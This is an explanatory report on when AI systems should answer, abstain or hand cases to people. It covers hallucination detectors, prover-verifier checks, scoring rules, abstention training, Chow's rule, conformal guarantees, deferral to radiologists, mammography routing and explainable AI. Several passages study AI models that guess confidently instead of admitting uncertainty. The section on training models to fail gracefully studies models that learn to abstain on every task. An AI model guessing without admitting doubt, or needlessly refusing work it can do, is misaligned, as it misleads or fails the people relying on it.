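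Using the circuit as a detector worked better than amplifying it. The team trained a small network on the contributions of the circuit's components, and the rate of needless abstention fell to 12.7%. The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with about 0.84 for an earlier detector that also uses activations, and 0.53 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy scored low partly because of the task. A model that says "I don't know" ten times has an entropy of zero, just like a model that repeats one answer ten times. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main concern in the pneumonia example. The circuit detector and the earlier one both need the model's activations, which a hospital usually cannot see if it uses a model over the internet.

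### A second model as checker

A hospital that sees only the text can use another model to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a procedure in which one model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the exchange can continue for up to 12 rounds. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

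The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system reported 77% of its answers. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. The system used about three model calls per question. Asking Sonnet each question eight times took more calls but did better. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right.

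The verifier can still catch some errors that comparing repeated answers misses. In 12 cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer eight times. A stricter version of the procedure, in which the verifier had to make at least one challenge, withheld 8 of these 12, but it also withheld 27 of the 130 right answers on which all eight samples agreed. When the system reported an answer only if it passed both checks, coverage was 54% and 96.3% of the reported answers were right.

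The procedure can mislead when the verifier has too little knowledge of the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right, about 7 percentage points lower than for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly assess and accepted those it could not. With the stronger pair of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others. Computing this gap between accepted and other answers requires the correct answers, although the paper presents the gap's disappearance as a warning sign that does not require them.

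### Why models guess

Most tests of language models count right answers and give nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing never lowers the score, so developers who choose models by such scores favour those that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this is why hallucinations persist. They say hallucinations originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that rarely or never appeared in its training data, but it can still produce a plausible date.

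A model can have the highest accuracy on a test and still rarely abstain from questions it cannot answer correctly. In spring 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy on the test up to then, but of the questions the model did not get right, it answered nearly nine in ten wrongly instead of abstaining (its hallucination rate). Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would therefore get 57 right, answer about 38 wrongly and abstain on about 5, which means roughly two in five of its answers were wrong.

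Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently helped. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

A different scoring rule removes the reward for guessing. Terven and colleagues give 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. If p is the probability of being right, the average score for answering is

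p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than τ. When τ is 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.75 points on average.

### Training models to abstain

Abstention training teaches a model to say "I don't know". R-Tuning finds training questions that the model cannot answer and fine-tunes it to abstain on them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and an algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%.

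Both methods can reduce errors, but the model may also have become better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. If r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything and c is the coverage after training, the new selective risk is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, then learns to abstain on 300, including 240 it would have got wrong. Abstaining lowers its error rate from 40% to 23%, because 160 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, 125 errors remain and the rate falls to 18%.

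On average, the original model had been wrong on 84% of the questions where TruthRL abstained, almost the same as the 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a separate confidence score afterwards. The table shows average error rates over nine combinations of model and question set. In each column, all the methods answer the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.

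| System | Compared with R-Tuning | Compared with TruthRL | Compared with UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-trained model | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Original model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Accuracy-trained model with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

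The accuracy-trained model with a probe had the lowest average error rate in every column. It beat TruthRL on average because of one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, and its error rate was slightly higher on the other two. Engineers can also change its coverage by moving a threshold. They have much less control over TruthRL's coverage, which changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings when it was retrained with different rewards for abstaining. But accuracy training often made the Llama model's token probabilities and semantic entropy worse at ranking errors, so engineers should fit the probe after that training.

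Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separate component. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer was right, and used it to decide which of the original model's answers to release. On TriviaQA, this gave 31% coverage with a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20% coverage and a 23% error rate for the recalibrated P(True) score. On NQ-Open, the error rate was 43%, and the system scored slightly worse than one that always abstains. The researchers had calibrated the judge only on TriviaQA, so its probabilities did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

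Their experiments with reinforcement learning were inconclusive, possibly in part because the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If every response attempts an answer, a larger τ lowers all the rewards equally and the comparison does not change. The model can learn from the penalty for errors only if some of the responses are abstentions.

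The opposite problem is that a model can learn to abstain on everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. In a maze task with c at 0.4, standard algorithms soon produced a policy that always took the fallback. Each update shrinks as one outcome approaches certainty, so a policy that almost always falls back has almost no way to return to solving the task. The team's method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

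J = (1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. As p_S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the model back towards solving tasks.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt setting how cautious it should be. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply a success rate of at most 17.8%, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was not confident before it abstained, although written reasoning does not always faithfully explain a model's behaviour. In other subjects, on questions that have no reliable answer, its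 F1 score for abstaining was 0.68 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size.

### Handing over a question before answering

Most of these checks need a finished answer, so computation is wasted if the system then discards that answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. Each model first tried every training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for choosing to solve the solvable problems and delegate the rest.

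Training a model to assess its own ability can change that ability. Models that the team fine-tuned to output only the label kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning stayed at about their original level. The team therefore retested every model after training and compared its decisions with what it could then solve.

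A trained Qwen3-4B chose whether to solve or delegate mathematics problems with an F1 score of 0.80, averaged over the two choices. Using the lowest token probability in one finished answer gave 0.76, agreement between five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy 0.75. The gain is small, but the model needed only about 150 tokens to explain and make its decision. On programming problems, each model's decisions matched its own abilities better than a rule based on which problems a different model had failed, so the decisions reflected more than general difficulty.

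Yang and colleagues then let small models send mathematics problems to a 235-billion-parameter model, which was right 86% of the time. Qwen3-4B alone was right 69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when Qwen3-4B chose which problems to send, compared with 72% when the same number were chosen at random. However, the label for mathematics is lenient, because a problem counts as solvable if the model solves it once in five attempts. A single answer to such a problem would be wrong 80% of the time.

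### How errors build up in agents

An agent may search for information, edit files and run programs before it finishes a task, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, an agent completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Catching errors during the task helps considerably. If a detector finds a share d of the errors and the agent corrects them, the probability of success becomes

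(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

When d is 80%, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the agent succeeds 82% of the time. Assuming a d of 80% is demanding, since the detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* caught about 63% of agent failures, and it judged whole runs, not single steps. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would also raise about five false alarms in every 100 steps, and less than one true alarm.

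The steps in a real task are rarely independent. A misunderstanding at the start can make every later step wrong, while an agent that tests its own work may fix an earlier mistake. The incentive to take risks can also change during a task. Arora and colleagues studied this with Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player uncovers squares and loses if one hides a mine. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that take 8 moves and tested it on 500 puzzles that take 12.

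When Arora and colleagues rewarded a model only for finishing the puzzle, it succeeded in 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly in the second half of the game. Near the end, a risky move still had some chance of a reward, while a safe but unfinished game received none. When they gave half the reward for unfinished games that avoided mines, errors fell to 6.0% and success rose to 77.4%. They suggest that the safer moves left the puzzle easier to finish. They did not test coding agents or long tasks.

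Agents still depend heavily on people for longer tasks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The figure covers only successful tasks, so it does not show how often an agent failed when nobody intervened.

An agent that needs help may not ask for it. Yang and colleagues gave two small models 722 programming problems and the option to delegate each one. At first, the models delegated almost none, although their first attempts solved only 56% and 68% of the problems. After special training on mathematics or science, they delegated between 8% and 17%, still far fewer than they got wrong at the first attempt.

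## Turning a warning into a decision to act, abstain or ask

Whether a system should hand over a case depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong, the loss from a wrong answer and the loss from getting help. Chow's rule (1970) combines the three to minimise the average loss.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 1 to having a radiologist review a film, 20 to accepting a wrong output from the classifier and 0 to accepting a right one. Assume also that the radiologist never makes mistakes. If the output has a probability q of being wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of 20q. The hospital should therefore send the film to the radiologist when 20q is greater than 1, that is, when the chance of error is above 5%.

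If a review costs C_r and an error costs C_e, the hospital should send a film for review when the probability of an error, q, is greater than C_r / C_e. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that a review has to cost less than an error, since otherwise accepting every output would cost less.

Under this rule, the X-ray classifier reports pneumonia when its probability is above 95%, reports no pneumonia when it is below 5%, and hands over every case in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter as long as it is on the right side of the threshold, so 96% and 99% lead to the same decision. The thresholds need not be symmetrical. If a missed pneumonia costs 20 and a false alarm costs 4, the classifier should still report no pneumonia only below 5%, but it can report pneumonia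 above 75%.

Radiologists also make mistakes. If the radiologist is wrong on 3% of films, a review costs 1 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.6 on average, so the hospital should hand over a film only when the model's chance of error is above 1.6/20, or 8%. The cost of a review can also vary by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this. If the review itself costs 4 instead of 1 at night because someone has to call the radiologist in, the threshold rises to 23%.

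The rule depends on correct probabilities. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that the largest class probability is the best possible score for this decision if it is calibrated. Suppose instead that the classifier gives a confidence of 0.96 to films on which it is right only 90% of the time. The rule accepts these outputs at an average cost of 2 each, when review by a perfect radiologist would have cost 1. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each category as a remedy.

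### A threshold with a guarantee

A hospital may be unable to put a number on the harm of a missed pneumonia but still want to limit the error rate among the films that nobody reviews. Engineers can choose a threshold using labelled films that they kept out of training. The error rate they measure on those films is only an estimate, so the true selective risk in the hospital example could be higher than the measured 2%.

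Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this by using an upper confidence bound, a value that the true risk exceeds only with a small probability δ. For each possible threshold, their method counts the n answers that the system would accept and the k of them that are wrong. It then computes the bound and chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below a limit α. The simpler of their two bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

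k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 16 errors in 800 films and δ at 5%, Hoeffding's bound is 2% + 4.3% = 6.3%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is about 3.0%, the error rate at which a sample of 800 would contain 16 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. A hospital that wants a selective risk of at most 5% could therefore use this threshold with the Clopper-Pearson bound but not with Hoeffding's.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open language models, all fairly old and small, with semantic entropy as the score. They randomly split each question set in half 100 times, each time choosing the threshold on one half and measuring the error rate on the other. The table shows average results for three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

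| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Limit of 5%: error rate, share answered | Limit of 10%: error rate, share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4%, 66% | 9.2%, 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1%, 39% | 9.0%, 61% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5%, 4% | 7.1%, 13% |

The method kept the error rates of the two better models within the limit. For Vicuna-13B, it found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was above the limit. Failing to find a threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, so the guarantee provides little assurance about the few splits in which the method finds one for a weak model. It may have found some of these thresholds by luck.

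The guarantee must also account for the number of thresholds tested. If engineers check 20 thresholds, each with a 5% chance of a misleading bound, the chance of at least one misleading bound is greater than 5%, so the proof divides δ by the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou skip this division in their experiments and justify this by citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order. That procedure must stop at the first threshold that fails, but their printed algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiments. On TriviaQA, where models write free-form answers, an automatic check accepts any answer similar enough to the reference answer. The guarantee limits the share of answers that fail this check, which may differ from the share that are false.

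### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out cases, but it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. For each of n held-out films, engineers compute a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 films, this is the 95th score.

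If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new film contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A film with 0.95 for pneumonia gets only the label "pneumonia". A film with 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.40 for no pneumonia gets both labels, and the system can hand the film to the radiologist. If the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within the cut-off, in which case the set contains the correct label.

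The 5% limit on misses is an average over all films, including those given both labels, which can never be misses. If a weak classifier gives both labels to half of the films, all of the misses are in the other half, so up to one in ten of the films with a single label could be labelled wrongly. Dong and Shinnou therefore bound the error rate among accepted answers directly.

### When the cases change

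Both guarantees assume that held-out and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of a move to a second hospital, the classifier was wrong on 40 of the 920 films above the confidence threshold at the first hospital. If the engineers had fixed that threshold in advance, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate would be about 5.6%. At the second hospital, the classifier was wrong on 57 of the 234 films above the same threshold, or 24%. The bound would still be 5.6%, because the calculation uses only films from the first hospital.

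The second hospital needs its own labelled films to get a valid guarantee. Radiologists there can label a random sample of the films that a fixed threshold accepts. If the model makes no errors on 59 of these films, the sample shows with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. If it makes one error, they need a sample of 93. The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same, so engineers have to repeat the calibration after an update.

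### The reader's accuracy on difficult films

A limit on selective risk applies only to the films the system labels. In the hospital example, the classifier labels 800 films, 784 of them correctly, so the team's total accuracy also depends on how many of the other 200 the radiologist reads correctly. The table also gives the total cost, counting 1 unit for each review and 20 for each error.

| Radiologist's accuracy on the 200 films | Accuracy on all 1,000 films | Total cost |
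|---|---|---|
| No review, classifier answers all | 92.0% | 1,600 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 920 |
| 75% | 93.4% | 1,520 |
| 68% | 92.0% | 1,800 |
| 60% | 90.4% | 2,120 |

The classifier is right on 136 of the 200 films, or 68%. If the radiologist is right on fewer, the team does worse than the classifier alone. Once we count the cost of reviews, she has to be right on at least 73% for the hand-over to be worthwhile. Her average accuracy on ordinary films may be a poor guide to her accuracy on these, because a blurred film or a faint shadow can be difficult for her too.

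Learning to defer takes this into account by modelling the person's errors as well as the classifier's. Engineers train a classifier f together with a rule d, which is 1 for a film the system hands over and 0 otherwise. The loss for each film is

L = (1 − d) × [f is wrong] + d × ([the person is wrong] + c)

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The system minimises the average loss by handing film x to the person when q(x) > h(x) + c, where q(x) and h(x) are the classifier's and the person's chances of error on that film. This is Chow's rule with the 3% replaced by an estimate for each film.

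For example, suppose the classifier has a 12% chance of error on each of two films, and c is 5%. The radiologist has a 2% chance of error on the first film, and 2% + 5% is less than 12%, so the classifier should hand it over. The second film shows something that radiologists often miss, and her chance of error is 15%, so the classifier should answer. A rule based on her average error rate of 3% would hand over both films.

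Training the two parts together also lets the classifier specialise in the films it will keep. However, engineers need the radiologist's decisions on many films as well as the correct labels, and a rule fitted to one radiologist may be wrong for another. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) notes that this research typically assumes the AI is allowed to make final decisions by itself.

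### Limited time and false alarms

Chow's rule treats each film separately, but a radiologist's time is limited. If the rule selects 200 films and she can review only 100, the hospital should choose the 100 with the largest q(x) − h(x). If this difference is 0.2 for the 100th film, reviewing it saves 20 × 0.2 = 4 units, so the time limit in effect raises the cost of a review from 1 unit to 4. False alarms also use up her time.

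The early use of facial recognition by South Wales Police shows how common false alarms can be. The system compared faces in live camera feeds with a watchlist and alerted an operator when the similarity was above a threshold. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) reports 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms from 15 deployments, so 91% of the alerts were wrong. He explains that police who want to find every wanted person have to set a low threshold, which produces many false alarms.

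As with unfamiliar films, most of a facial recognition system's alerts are wrong when the people it is looking for are rare. Privacy International's *Facial recognition spreads in Wales despite 92% false positive rate* reports that cameras monitored 170,000 people arriving for the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, and that 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts were wrong. If each alert concerned a different person, the system wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the crowd.

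South Wales Police operators checked each facial recognition alert before officers stopped anyone. For this reason, Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, suggest calling the technology "assisted" instead of "automated". They found that the share of correct alerts rose from 3% at the Champions League final to 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches, because the algorithm was new and operators had become more familiar with the settings. More recently, the Caerphilly Observer reported police data showing no incorrect interventions over five years. Police count an intervention only when they send an officer in response to an alert, so this figure leaves out any false alerts that operators rejected.

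Dietterich thinks an organisation that carefully checks every alarm could use such a system reliably. He doubts that an officer with a body camera could do so while confronting someone believed to be armed. The burden of a review therefore depends on who has to do it and when, as well as how long it takes.

### Scores that route mammograms

The largest field tests of routing by score have been in breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, the software displayed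 a "safety net" alert requesting a second look.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The software showed safety-net alerts in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. A system that cleared those examinations by itself would have missed these 20 cancers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag.

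The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often for examinations that it had tagged as normal. Before the researchers adjusted for this, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the reported difference depends on the adjustment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

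Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, are a better test of whether screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The MASAI trial in Sweden counted them after randomly assigning about 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

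The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the trial's earlier results. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with 44% less reading work, and 5.0 in the control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

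Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a change between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It is therefore good evidence that this arrangement greatly reduces reading time without making screening much worse, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test a system that clears women without a radiologist.

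### Models built for the team

In these screening programmes, a radiologist always makes the decision and can ignore the software. The most accurate model may then not be the one that helps most. Amin and colleagues assume that a person who is confident keeps their own answer. A person who is unsure follows the AI with probability

r = 1 − (the share of the person's confident cases in which the AI disagrees with them)

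Suppose that when a person is unsure, the AI is right in 80% of cases and the person alone would be right in 50%. If the AI disagrees with 30% of the person's confident answers, the person follows it in 70% of the unsure cases, and the team is right in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of them. If the AI disagrees with only 10% of the confident answers, the person follows it in 90% of the unsure cases, and the team is right in 77% of them.

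Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. The aligned model learns to give the same answers as people where people are confident, and the complementary model learns to be accurate where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of the model with the higher confidence. They tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right on 65.1% of the photographs. Teams were right on 69.1% with a standard model, 70.9% with a single model trained for team accuracy, and 75.1% with the two-model system.

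The people in this test were simulated. Their answers and confidence were based on 4,644 judgements of 500 images, but the formula for r determined when they followed advice. Because that formula rewards agreement, a system that agreed with people more often was likely to do well. The two-model system was right on 82.6% of the photographs by itself, so letting it answer alone would have been better in this test. The aligned model also learns people's confident mistakes along with their right answers. Real users might trust it less if they noticed that it agreed with them even when they were wrong.

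### When people choose to delegate

People can also decide in advance whether to let an AI act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong one could lose the team 5 points and barred all its members from trying again. Teams could mute an agent, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game.

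About 29% of the agents' answers were wrong, compared with 20% of the players'. An average agent's answer was still worth at least 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 5 = 5.6 points. Muting an agent could still help because some agents were much worse than others, and because a wrong answer also took away the human players' chance to give a right one. In learning to defer, too, the AI's accuracy matters only relative to that of the person who would otherwise answer.

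The researchers had to estimate how many points each team would have scored with different muting decisions, because nobody can know whether a player would have answered correctly if an agent had not interrupted. By these estimates, eight of the nine teams did better than if they had left their agents active, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The remaining team, which had strong players, muted its agents too readily.

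An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Teams made only 9% of muting decisions at the best moment. 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost them points, and 18% came too early, by about 10 questions on average. The paper also states that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if these figures are right. Teams had only a few answers from which to judge each agent, and they could not mute it for a single topic.

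## Why explainable AI is called a prerequisite for human-AI teams

The quiz teams judged each agent from a few answers and usually muted it too late. Proponents of explainable AI hold that for people to work well with a system, it must make its reasons and limits understandable as well as give answers.

### From teamwork to explanation

The argument starts with how people work together. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements. Team members must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. In an army exercise the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a shared display. The commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to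 check.

Team members need to predict one another because each plans around what the others will do. If a radiologist knows that a classifier often misses shadows behind the heart, she can look there herself. This knowledge is part of her mental model of the classifier, or her idea of what it does and where it fails.

She also needs to know when the classifier is close to its limits. Klein and colleagues give an example from aviation. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automatic controls can compensate without alerting the crew. The crew may notice the problem only when the controls can barely correct it, and then take over too late or unprepared.

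A learning system's limits are harder to know than a coworker's. People often predict what coworkers will do by considering how they themselves would think, but Klein and colleagues point out that this usually fails with machines. They add that a system may become less predictable when it adapts to its user. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report largely about military operations, adds that a user's mental model goes out of date if the system keeps learning or its maker updates it remotely with little notice.

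The proponents conclude that the system must make its workings and limits understandable. Dietterich reaches a similar conclusion from research on high-reliability organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. These organisations study near misses, seek several interpretations of any event, practise improvising and let any member halt operations. They also keep a small group of people constantly aware of what the whole system is doing. If AI is part of that system, Dietterich argues, the people in the team must be able to understand its structure and predict its behaviour. He also wants AI systems to model their own expertise and each operator's, so that they can send a problem to the right person.

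The US defence research agency DARPA made the strongest claim. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that explainable AI "will be essential" if users are to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their artificial partners. The programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to let users answer questions such as why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error. Gunning and Aha thought that only experiments with people could measure whether an explanation works. They proposed testing, for example, whether users can predict what the system will do next.

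The last step of the argument is weaker than the others, because a person can know a system's limits without knowing its reasons for any particular output. DARPA's definition of explainable AI covers both a system's rationale and its strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour. Klein and colleagues mostly ask for information about what a system is doing, what it can do and what it will do next. A hospital could provide some of that information with a table of the classifier's error rates for each type of film.

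### Display transparency and explanation

The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explanation. Display transparency is real-time information about what a system is doing, its level of confidence and what it will do next. An explanation gives the reasons for a past action or recommendation. For the X-ray classifier, a display might show the probability of pneumonia and whether the film resembles the training data, while an explanation might show which part of the film most influenced the output.

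Display transparency supports situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The committee thinks people who have to act quickly will rely mainly on the display. Explanations will mostly help them afterwards, by improving the mental model they bring to the next case. When people have time to study an explanation before deciding, both the display and the explanation can affect the decision directly.

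This is expert judgement, and the committee notes that researchers disagree about it. Some think that systems that learn make real-time displays more important, because users' mental models will often be wrong. Others think that people in demanding operations are too busy to evaluate an AI system, so they must learn about it in training and in reviews after the event. Time can be short in a hospital too, as the reading times in the German mammography study show.

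Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe what can happen when an explanation takes too long to understand. In their hypothetical example, an AI recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the controller often cannot understand the recommendations in time, he may start to ignore them, including the good ones, or follow them without understanding them.

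Experiments support display transparency more directly. The National Academies report describes a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), who gave people recommendations from a software agent and compared a basic display with one that added the agent's reasoning and one that added both its reasoning and its uncertainty.

| Change to the display | Correct use of the agent | Correct rejection of the agent |
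|---|---|---|
| Reasoning added to the basic display | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty added as well | +2% | +14% |

If these figures are percentage points, then compared with the basic display, the fullest one led people to reject 26 more of every 100 wrong recommendations and accept 13 more of every 100 right ones. Showing uncertainty helped almost entirely with wrong recommendations, while showing the reasoning helped with both kinds. The committee counts this as a study of display transparency, but a display of reasoning is close to what others would call an explanation. The result therefore cannot settle whether people need transparency or explanations.

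The report also cites a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found that transparency reduced the problems people have when they take over from automation they were not closely following. Results for uncertainty displays are less consistent. Some studies found that these displays improved performance, but the displays did not always increase trust, and at least one study found that they increased workload. The committee adds that the studies displayed very different types of information, so it is unclear which type is most valuable.

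A display can also only show doubt if the system has detected a reason for it. The committee is particularly concerned about systems that cannot recognise when they are near the limits of their abilities. If a metal token makes the X-ray classifier confidently wrong, even a clear display will show high confidence. According to Klein and colleagues, warnings based on a fixed threshold also typically come too early or too late.

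### How a warning and an explanation work together

In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that people need both warnings and explanations. They imagine a military analyst who uses a neural network to identify enemy vehicles in camera images. The network identifies one vehicle, and the explanation shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so she doubts the answer.

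A second vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. The network outputs high uncertainty, so the analyst knows not to trust its answer. An explanation alone could mislead her, because the network's internal features have no reliable meaning for an image so unlike the training data.

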